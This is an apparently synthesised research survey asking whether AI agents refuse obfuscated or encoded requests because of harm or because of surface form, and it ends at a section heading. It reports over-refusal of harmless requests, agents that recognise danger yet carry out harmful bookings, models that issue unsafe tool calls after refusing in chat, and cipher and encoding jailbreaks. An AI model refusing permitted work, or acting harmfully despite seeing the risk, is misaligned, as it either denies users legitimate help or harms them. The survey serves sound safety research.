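# Do AI agents refuse because of obfuscation or because of harm?

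## How to tell what a refusal responds to

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next call. Agents do not do everything that users ask. OpenAI's published rules for its models (OpenAI, 2025) require them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

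A refusal is a model declining a request, or one step of it, for safety or policy reasons, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Harm is the damage an action would do. A surface sign is a feature of how a request or file looks that can change without changing the effect. If an agent declines to run a script that consists of one long string of unreadable characters, that refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent was responding to harm or to a surface sign. The agent may have worked out that the script deletes the user's photographs, or it may have stopped at the unreadable characters and would also have refused an equally unreadable script that prints the date.

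### Refusals, blocks, failures and oversights

In a chat, a refusal is only a message. When a model has tools, a refusal must also keep it from producing an executable call, as Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. The step at which an agent refuses also matters, because it shows what the agent had seen by then. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, describes agents that went along with a misuse task at the first step and declined partway through. In the tasks of *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the instruction is always harmless and the danger appears only during execution, for instance when a document the agent is supposed to forward turns out to contain confidential credentials.

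Some apparent refusals do not come from the model. AI companies run classifiers, separate programs that monitor requests and replies and block those that seem to break policy. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers, lists three outcomes: a classifier stops the reply and the system reports "refusal" as the reason, a validation check rejects the input with an error code, or the model itself declines in ordinary text. Harmless security work can trigger the classifier for cyber harm, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and developers can have a different model answer the blocked request automatically, in which case the user may never notice the block.

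*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because all 117 of its runs ended before a single tool call. The paper attributes the zero to a policy filter rather than a lack of ability, which is plausible given that the same model earned 88.4% of the points on a set of defensive investigations. But the paper's refusal count combines filter blocks with apologetic text from the model, so the count alone cannot show whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

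An agent can also fail to cause harm because it could not do the task. A model that misreads an encoded instruction and replies with nonsense has not refused. The judging rules in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) count a garbled or irrelevant answer as a refusal only if it clearly declines. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools, has similar rules, which *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces. Those rules count declining on ethical or legal grounds as a refusal and list messages about technical trouble separately, along with replies that contain no refusal.

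*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had agents handle bookings and similar office work in which some bookings would hurt the person they were for. GPT-6.1-sol, at high reasoning effort, made the harmful booking in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it ran out of steps. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of caution.

An agent may also take a harmful step because it overlooks the problem. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that shares agenda notes with a user's colleagues and sends the entire document, including private notes. This tells us little about what the agent would refuse, since it never registered the problem. Zhou and colleagues check for this by separately measuring whether agents see the relevant information, whether they recognise the danger and how they act. Their server logs show that agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the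 relevant runs. Many made the booking anyway, even though agents flagged the danger when asked about those same pages.

### Obfuscation, encoding and packing

Obfuscation means rewriting text or code so that it is hard to read but has the same meaning or effect. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on screening JavaScript packages for malware, gives a harmless example. A one-line program that prints "Hello World!" takes up 6 tokens (the fragments in which a language model reads text). After an off-the-shelf tool obfuscates it, the program takes up 790 tokens and still prints "Hello World!". Companies obfuscate code to protect their intellectual property. Developers also bundle code, merging many source files into one to simplify distribution and speed up web pages. They may not intend to hide anything, but the merged file can run to several megabytes, and some automated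 scanners skip files that large.

Encoding means rewriting data in another alphabet or number system in a way that anyone can reverse without a key. Base64, which represents data with 64 printable characters, turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=". Programs use it to send images, attachments and other non-text data through channels built for text. But Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a language model that flagged a harmless package, with over 5,000 downloads a week, as malicious because it contained a Base64 string of bundled code.

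Packing compresses or encrypts a whole program so that it unpacks itself when run. For example, if a calculator program is packed with UPX, a popular packer, the file on disk holds compressed data and a short unpacking routine. When the user starts the file, the routine restores the original program in memory and runs it, and the calculator works as before. Packing makes files smaller, and *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) notes that software companies also use it to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. Packing hinders static analysis, which means judging a program from its file without running it. Dynamic analysis, which means running the program in isolation and watching what it does, works better on packed programs but takes far more computing power, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a test environment.

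Malware authors also use all of these techniques, which is why the techniques work as surface signs. Other surface signs have nothing to do with code. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' refusals in security tasks often depend on the web address in the request rather than the machine it points to, so agents turn down work on harmless test servers.

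### The two-by-two test

To separate the influence of harm from that of form, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other still. That takes four kinds of item: a harmful action in plain form, the same harmful action in obfuscated form, a harmless action in plain form, and the same harmless action in obfuscated form. The experimenter gives many items of each kind to the agent and records the share it refuses. Write HP and HO for the refusal rates on harmful items, plain and obfuscated, and BP and BO for the rates on harmless (benign) ones. Then:

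Harm effect = ½ × [(HP − BP) + (HO − BO)]

Surface effect = ½ × [(HO − HP) + (BO − BP)]

The harm effect is the average increase in the refusal rate when the action changes from harmless to harmful and its form stays the same. The surface effect is the average increase when the form changes from plain to obfuscated and the action stays the same. The table gives the expected refusal rates under three pure hypotheses. Under the last, the agent would refuse a harmful action if it recognized the harm, but obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

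| | Refusals follow harm | Refusals follow form | Obfuscation hides harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain (HP) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful, obfuscated (HO) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless, plain (BP) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless, obfuscated (BO) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm effect | 100 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Surface effect | 0 points | 100 points | −50 points |

Real agents will fall somewhere in between, and the averages can then mislead. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of HP items, 60% of HO, 5% of BP and 35% of BO. Its surface effect is zero, even though obfuscation makes it accept an extra 30% of the harmful items and refuse an extra 30% of the harmless ones. Both changes matter to anyone who uses the agent, so a report should give the four rates alongside the averages.

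Many safety tests contain only harmful items, so they can't show whether an agent refuses because of harm or because of obfuscation. If every item is both harmful and obfuscated, a refusal rate near 100% fits both explanations equally well, as the HO row shows. Adding plain harmful items shows whether obfuscation affects refusals of harmful material, but measuring the effect of harm also requires harmless items as a baseline. Without them, an agent that refuses 95% of harmful items in either form may judge harm well, or it may refuse 95% of everything.

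Zhou and colleagues designed their test to catch agents that avoid harm only because they fail to finish tasks. Each harmful task has a harmless twin that differs in one fact. In one pair, the agent books a spa session for a pregnant client who has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C; the hot tub is at 40 °C in the harmful version and at 32 °C in the twin. The five proprietary configurations they tested did the harmful thing in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins, so part of their low harm rate came from failing to complete tasks. These pairs vary the harm while keeping the task's appearance almost constant. Separating the two influences also requires pairs with the same effect and a different appearance. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested all four combinations of harm and appearance on chat models, with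 alarming words as the surface sign, and found that harm mattered more.

The obfuscated half is hard to build well. The experimenter must check that both forms do the same thing, and obfuscation usually makes an item much longer as well as stranger (132 times longer in the "Hello World!" case). An agent that fails only because an item is long could be mistaken for one that reacts to how suspicious it looks.

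### When obfuscation is fair evidence of harm

A positive surface effect is not necessarily a mistake. If malicious scripts come in obfuscated form more often than harmless ones do, then obfuscation is evidence of malice, and a careful judge should give it some weight. Bayes' rule says how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a script is malicious before anyone looks at its form. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious scripts that have the feature, divided by the share of harmless scripts that have it.

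In an example with invented numbers, 1 script in 1,000 is malicious, and 60% of malicious scripts and 5% of benign scripts are obfuscated. Among a million scripts, 600 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 benign ones are obfuscated, so the probability that an obfuscated script is malicious is 600 / 50,550, or about 1.2%. In terms of odds, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 60 / 5 = 12, so the posterior odds are 12 to 999.

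Obfuscation multiplies the odds that a script is malicious by twelve, but an obfuscated script is still almost certainly harmless. An agent that refused every obfuscated script would have a false negative rate (the share of harmful items it passes) of 40% and a false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags) of 5%. Even with that low false positive rate, it would refuse about 83 harmless scripts for each malicious one it stopped. On these numbers, the rule is worthwhile only if running one malicious script does more damage than 83 needless refusals. That might be true of a script with access to a company's payroll, but it is very unlikely to be true of one in a throwaway test folder.

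The probability that an obfuscated script is malicious depends on both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. If 1 script in 10 were malicious, as might be true of attachments that a mail filter had set aside, the same likelihood ratio would give a probability of 57%. The ratio may also be much lower than 12. Aghakhani and colleagues report that about 75% of malicious Windows programs and up to 50% of benign ones are packed, which puts the ratio nearer 1.5. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues hold that such patterns alone should not count as evidence of malice. That is strictly too strong, since any ratio above 1 is some evidence, but it is close to right as practical advice when malicious files are rare.

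A script's form also deserves limited weight because it is only indirect evidence of what the script does, and an agent can often find that out directly. Once the agent has decoded a script and found that all it does is print the date, it learns very little more from the encoding.

### Three reasons to refuse

An agent may refuse an obfuscated item because it judges the action harmful, because it takes the obfuscation as a sign of harm, or because it cannot read the content and so cannot check it. The last two reasons are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. An agent that treats Base64 as a mark of malice needs better calibration. Refusing to run a file it cannot inspect may be sensible, even if the agent thinks the file is probably fine, and the remedy then is to provide a readable copy or a safe place to test the file.

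*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) draws the same distinctions for programs that scan skill files, the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. It attributes 6% of the scanners' false alarms to content the scanner could not adequately review, 3% to content it judged harmful, and under 1% to obfuscated or hidden content. These shares may not carry over to agents deciding whether to act.

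A case in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, shows how the reasons can mix. A skill file told an agent to rename some spreadsheets with a bundled program that came only as machine code. The agent found text inside the program that hinted at junk files, tried it on copies of the spreadsheets and saw nothing wrong there. It still refused to run the program on the real folder and did the renaming itself, correctly. Caution about an opaque file and suspicion of a specific harm both seem to have played a part. (The program wrote its junk to a fixed place in the real workspace, so the trial run had already done the damage.)

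An agent's explanation for a refusal is more text from the same model, and it need not match what drove the decision. In the *SEAM* tests, several models described the danger in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking. Researchers do sort refusals by the reason given. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes a claimed lack of capability from an appeal to the model's own rules. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, separates refusals for lack of evidence from refusals for safety and has a third label for those that give no clear reason.

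Behaviour is the better guide, but the two-by-two alone cannot distinguish suspicion of the form from inability to read the content, since both raise refusals of harmless obfuscated items. Giving the agent the decoded text alongside the encoded file helps distinguish them. If the agent declined the file at first but goes ahead once it has the decoded text, it probably refused because it could not read the file. If it still declines even though the decoded text is harmless, it is reacting to the form.

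## Controlled experiments on chat models

The experiments that come closest to testing all four combinations of obfuscation and harm use chat models without tools. These models can only write answers, so harm here means the damage a helpful answer would make possible.

### Alarming words

Chat models sometimes refuse a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Röttger and colleagues (2024) call this "exaggerated safety". Their test for it, XSTest, uses 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) similarly puts alarming words in harmless settings, such as "shoot" in competitive gaming and "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

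Kwon used XSTest for one cell of a full two-by-two. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Kwon sorted them by whether they contained at least one word from a list covering violence, drugs, hacking and similar subjects. The alarming harmless prompts came from XSTest, and the plain harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each cell held 120 prompts, and Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at any results. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, refused these shares:

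| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

With alarming words in place of obfuscation, the formulas for the two effects give:

Harm effect = ½ × [(100 − 8) + (100 − 59)] = 66.5 points

Surface effect = ½ × [(100 − 100) + (59 − 8)] = 25.5 points

Harm affected refusals more than alarming words did, although alarming words still had a large effect, all of it on harmless prompts. Kwon's logistic regression gives the same ranking, with coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words. The ranking is sound, but the size of the harm coefficient means little, because ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for the effect of harm when a model refuses every harmful prompt. The number then depends on how the software limits large coefficients.

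Qwen already refused every plain harmful prompt, so alarming words could not raise that rate any further. The harmful row shows that Qwen did not need alarming words to refuse, but they might have raised a lower refusal rate. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of plain harmful ones and 12% of alarming harmless ones. Kwon does not report the rate for plain harmless prompts. If it lies between 0% and 12%, the harm effect is between 50.5 and 56.5 points and the surface effect between 3.5 and 9.5. The 7-point difference between the harmful cells could easily be chance, because with 120 prompts in each, its standard error would be about 6 points.

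Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 1. On Qwen, the average score was 0.98 for both kinds of harmful prompt, 0.23 for the alarming but harmless XSTest prompts and 0.04 for plain harmless ones. Qwen refused most of the XSTest prompts even though the probe mostly scored them as harmless. An earlier version of the analysis concluded that refusal depends on a different internal feature from harm, but Kwon withdrew that claim after finding that these over-refusals had produced most of the apparent separation between the two.

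The experiment has several weaknesses, some of which Kwon points out. The two harmless cells come from different datasets, so the 51-point difference between them also reflects any other differences between XSTest and Alpaca, and Kwon treats it as an upper bound. Only 54 of the safe XSTest prompts contain a word from Kwon's list, so at least 66 of the 120 prompts in the alarming harmless cell contain none, and that cell measures something broader than vocabulary. The harmful prompts share a source, but the plain ones are different requests (insider trading, for instance) rather than edited copies of the alarming ones.

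Kwon counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which can overcount or undercount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with two judge models. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%. Errors of that size wouldn't overturn Kwon's main result, but they could obscure a 7-point difference.

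### Changing a single word

Editing a prompt avoids the problem of comparing different datasets. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) changed prompts one word at a time and tested them on eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

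These effects look larger than Kwon's, at least for harmful requests, probably because the researchers chose their prompts differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of Kwon's AdvBench prompts, however they were worded. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita used prompts that models answered at least some of the time, or harmless prompts that models refused, so one word could change the decision. Cyber defenders also run into such keyword effects, since their ordinary vocabulary sounds like an attacker's.

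It is less clear that the models were reacting to the word and ignoring the request. In one test, the researchers appended the words a model was most sensitive to, and 98.6% of the resulting refusals discussed the added word as though the user had asked about it. The model seems to have misread the request as harmful. In a separate chat, the same model could often pick out the stray word, but it refused more often anyway. An alarming word can therefore cause a refusal by changing how the model interprets the request, so harm and form are harder to separate than the two-by-two suggests.

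Recent large models have mostly stopped refusing XSTest's safe prompts. The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of them, compared with 59% for a much smaller model that Kwon tested. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. XSTest has been public for years, and developers may have trained against similar prompts, so low refusal rates on it don't show that a model has stopped reacting to surface signs. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, most of the apparent over-refusal came from Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

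Models also differ widely in how readily they refuse any request. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology prompts to a range of models and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refuse harmful prompts more often also refuse harmless borderline prompts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore partly reflects a low threshold for refusing. This matters for encoded requests because most studies of them report refusal rates only for harmful prompts.

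### Encoded requests

The best-known prediction about encoded requests comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who called the underlying problem mismatched generalisation. A language model learns to read many formats in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text, but safety training covers far fewer formats. A model might therefore decode a harmful request and answer it because it was never trained to refuse requests in that form. If so, encoding should make models refuse harmful requests less often, as in the "obfuscation hides harm" column of the earlier table. Yuan and colleagues (2024) supported this prediction with tests in which some ciphers almost always got past leading models of the time in several categories of harm.

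Those studies provide little evidence about harmless requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt included one harmless control prompt and noticed that a model sometimes refused it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) read eleven papers on attacks that transform prompts and found only one that reported how often models wrongly flagged transformed harmless prompts.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested how accurately five models decrypted harmless texts and harmful instructions in nine ciphers. The models only had to decrypt the messages, not follow them, so the paper treats declining a harmful instruction as over-refusal. Across the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 71% of the harmless texts exactly, but 46% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o decrypted 48% of the harmless texts and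 42% of the harmful instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could decrypt so little that their results reveal almost nothing about safety.

Accuracy can drop because a model refuses or because it makes mistakes. The paper's partial-credit scores, which are higher for decryptions that are nearly right, help distinguish the two. On text in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and its score for overlapping phrases fell almost as far, from 1.00 to 0.65. This is consistent with Claude refusing about a third of the messages and decrypting the rest. On Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Most of those failures were mistakes in messages that Claude had largely decoded, not refusals. The Caesar result shows only that harm affects what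 Claude does with encoded text. Measuring what the encoding added would require a plain-text version of the task.

Maskey and colleagues also tested a filter that looks only at the form of a text and rejects improbable-looking text before the model reads it. With the filter in front of GPT-4o, exact decryption of Caesar text fell from 90% to 10% for harmless messages and from 76% to 6% for harmful instructions. The filter barely affected Morse code, whether the message was harmful or not.

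### A two-by-two with encoding

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of harm and encoding. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in plain text and in encoded form, to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main encoding replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so a human reader would notice almost no difference. They told the model in a short introduction that the text was encoded. The effects in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's refusal rates.

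| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded | Harm effect | Surface effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 99% | 10% | 99% | 41 points | 48 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 91% | 11% | 30% | 71 points | 9 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 93% | 16% | 48% | 62 points | 15 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 91% | 1% | 63% | 32.5 points | 57.5 points |

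Llama refused nearly every encoded request, harmful or harmless, while Qwen still distinguished the two fairly well. A test with only harmful encoded prompts would have missed this difference and made the four models look about equally safe, because they all refused between 91% and 99% of those prompts. Encoding raised Mistral's refusals of harmless requests even more than its refusals of harmful ones, which rose from 38% to 91%. Judged on harmful requests alone, Mistral would have looked safer under encoding than in plain text.

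These results do not fit the 2023 prediction, since harmful requests did not succeed more often. But a second encoding, which writes letters in a bold mathematical typeface, gave different results. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Compared with plain text, its refusal rate was 33 points lower for harmful requests and 31 points higher for harmless ones, so the two changes nearly cancel, giving a surface effect of about −1 point. Tülu's refusals fell from 95% to 44% for harmful requests, much as mismatched generalisation predicts, and from 16% to 6% for harmless ones. Qwen hardly changed. Whether encoding raises or lowers refusals evidently depends on both the model and the encoding, and two encodings are too few to show which outcome is more common.

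The researchers then kept the introduction saying that the request was encoded, but left the request itself in plain text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Since the text was readable, Llama was reacting to being told that it was encoded, not to being unable to check the content. The introduction also explains most of Tülu's increase. It made no real difference for Qwen (12% against 11%), where the unusual characters accounted for the change in its refusals.

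Training can somewhat reduce this kind of over-refusal. Tülu's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of post-training, whose data includes harmless prompts meant to reduce over-refusal. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmless plain requests fell from 45% to 16%, and refusals of harmless encoded ones fell from 79% to 48%. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell only from 99% to 94%. The benefit carried over to encoded text, which counts against a strong version of the 2023 hypothesis. But after the last stage, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was still much smaller for encoded text (46 points) than for plain text (80 points).

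### Refusing and failing to decode

Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked that the models could read the encoded requests by asking each one to decode and restate them. With look-alike letters, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful requests and nearly as many of the harmless ones. The exception was Tülu, which decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones. Differences in comprehension therefore can't explain much of the table. Mistral couldn't read any requests in the bold typeface, and its refusal rate on them was 100% for both harmful and harmless requests.

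Models also respond to encoded prompts by repeating them. The researchers in this study instructed the judge to count a repeated prompt or an irrelevant answer as a refusal, and when they gave it only encoded text, it recorded a refusal every time. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded prompts given to models that also take images, describes the opposite risk, that ordinary scoring rules can count a repeated harmless question as an answer and a repeated harmful request as harmful content.

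For the look-alike letters, removing the echoes hardly changed the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests. The effect of irrelevant answers is harder to rule out. Two other models relabelled a sample of 200 replies from the study. After weighting, one classed 63% of the judged refusals as echoes or irrelevant answers, and the other classed 49% that way, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often the models explicitly declined. This is less of a problem in the experiment that added only the introduction, because its requests were in ordinary text, though a model could still echo the request or give an irrelevant answer.

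These results show that encoding can make small open models refuse harmless text that they can read. The researchers chose their thresholds using the same 200 prompts that they report on. The experiments do not measure how often the strongest current models refuse harmless encoded text, and giving a model tools can also change its refusals.

### Requests to break a rule

Some requests look suspicious because of the type of request they are. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to help write 1,290 test cases in which a user wants to get round a rule. In most cases, the rule has an obvious defect or the user has a compelling reason to break it. For example, a housing policy might discriminate against families, or an employer might have changed a workplace rule retroactively. The control cases involve fair rules that deserve to be followed. Because every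 user asks for help breaking a rule, the type of request stays roughly constant while its merits vary.

Across 18 model configurations from seven families, the models refused 75.4% of requests to get around the indefensible rules and 95.8% of requests to get around the fair ones, so the merits of the rule changed the refusal rate by about 20 points. Some indefensible-rule cases called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. When the researchers excluded those cases, the models still refused 59.6%, and the difference from the fair rules grew to 33 points. The study included no comparison requests without rule-breaking, so it cannot be used to estimate a surface effect.

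"Refused" here includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route but did not help the user do what they had asked. Directing a tenant to a complaints procedure would count as a refusal, even though the tenant might find it useful.

The judge model found that models had considered the argument against the rule before declining in 56.5% of the refusals of indefensible-rule requests. Human reviewers found that the judge overcounted these cases, so the true share is lower. Still, as in the *SEAM* tests, models often recognised a problem without acting on it.

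The models varied more in their willingness to help than in their judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about indefensible rules but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones, and this 24.5-point difference is only slightly above the average. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the indefensible-rule requests. Some of these refusals may not be over-refusals, because breaking a bad rule can still expose the user to prosecution or injure someone else. The judge recorded such a concern in about 70% of the replies that did not help, although Pattison and colleagues think that figure is too high.

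## Tests of agents that act through tools

In tests so far, agents have refused harmful requests less often than chat models. If refusals depended only on harm, agents would refuse at least as often, because an agent does the damage itself, while a chat model only gives an answer that someone else would have to use.

### From chat to tool calls

Rodríguez and colleagues put AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open models and changed the setting step by step. In the chat setting, the models had no tools and answered in words. The researchers then told the models to behave like agents, still without tools. Next they made tools visible, including the functions that would carry out the request, but asked for an answer in words. In the last setting they told the models to act. The models refused these shares of the requests:

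| Model | Chat | Tools visible, asked for words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

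Telling the models to behave like agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, and telling them to act lowered refusals further. Larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen3-32B ended with a much lower refusal rate than Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-70B ended with a much higher rate than Llama-3.1-8B.

The real gap may be wider than the table shows. A judge model scored the chat replies, but in the settings with tools the researchers checked for calls to the harmful functions. If they counted every reply without such a call as a refusal, they also counted confused replies and replies that gave harmful advice in text.

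The researchers could still tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. *SSP-Bench* found similar differences in threshold between chat models, but here the threshold changed within a single model.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked at individual requests that a model had already refused in chat. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested each one in chat, with tools, and with tools plus wording that pressed the model to comply. They then used twenty fixed rules to check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or leaving out a required approval. The rules raised false alarms on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools.

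| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Same, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Command R made unsafe calls least often, in large part because it tended not to use tools, even for harmless requests. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

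The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the other versions named specific tools to use, so the gap reflects both having tools and receiving a more explicit instruction. A safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) lowered the rate of unsafe calls in all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to restore the missing refusals by changing the models' internal activity. They found a pattern associated with refusal, which was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and reset it to its chat level. This reversed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model made no call at all. Strengthening the pattern enough to stop nearly every unsafe call also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. Such an intervention can make an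 agent look more cautious without making it better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

A refusal rate measured in chat is therefore a poor estimate of an agent's refusal rate, at least for open models of this size. Neither study tested the strongest proprietary models. Both used only requests in readable language, so they provide little evidence about obfuscation.

### Code, descriptions and web addresses

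An older benchmark, *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), varied the form of a risky action while keeping its effect roughly the same. It contains 30 Python examples of each of 25 kinds of risky operation, such as deleting system files or running code with security flaws. GPT-4 turned every example into a short summary and a detailed description in ordinary English. An agent that received the English versions had to write the code itself before running it. The agents worked in isolated containers, and scripts checked what had happened there.

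These are the results for an agent built on GPT-3.5. The "failed" column is whatever remains after refusals and completed operations.

| Form of the request | Refused | Failed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 1.6% | 79.3% |
| Code with a persuasive introduction | 33.6% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Short summary | 10.0% | 20.9% | 69.1% |
| Detailed description | 5.3% | 6.3% | 88.4% |

The agent refused code almost twice as often as a summary of the same operation, and more than three times as often as a detailed description. It may have treated code itself as a warning sign. Code may also have made the harm easier to see, because it shows exactly which file will be deleted. The detailed descriptions count somewhat against this second explanation, since they also spelled out the operation step by step but drew the fewest refusals. However, when the agent writes the code itself from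 a description, it may not judge that code as it would judge code it was given. Testing harmless operations in the same forms would have helped to separate these explanations, but RedCode's operations are all risky.

The persuasive introduction is easier to interpret because the code stayed the same. The introduction encouraged the agent to run the code, yet refusals rose by 14.5 points. The agent seems to have found the encouragement suspicious and reacted to how the request was presented, which may be reasonable.

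The agents tested also refused operations on the operating system and its files more often than they refused buggy code, whose damage is less direct. Agents may be responding to harm, or they may be recognising the names of sensitive files.

In a smaller test, Guo and colleagues asked a different agent to fetch harmful web pages. The agent refused 23% of the requests when the addresses contained words such as "dangerous". When the researchers replaced those words with random characters but kept the same pages, it refused 0.8%, so nearly all of the refusals depended on the words in the address. Jones and colleagues saw the reverse error, in which requests involving harmless test servers were refused.

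These agents are two years old, and current models may behave differently. Safety instructions in the system prompt widened the gap between refusals of code and refusals of the English versions. The most effective instructions raised refusals of code to 35.9%, but refusals of detailed descriptions to only 10.9%.

The amount of text around a request can also change whether an agent refuses it. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with very long inputs, reports that added text raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful requests from about 5% to about 40%, but lowered Grok 4 Fast's from about 80% to about 10%. Obfuscation also makes code longer, so in an experiment that does not control for length, the added length could make obfuscation appear to raise or lower refusals, depending on the model.

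### One tool, several descriptions

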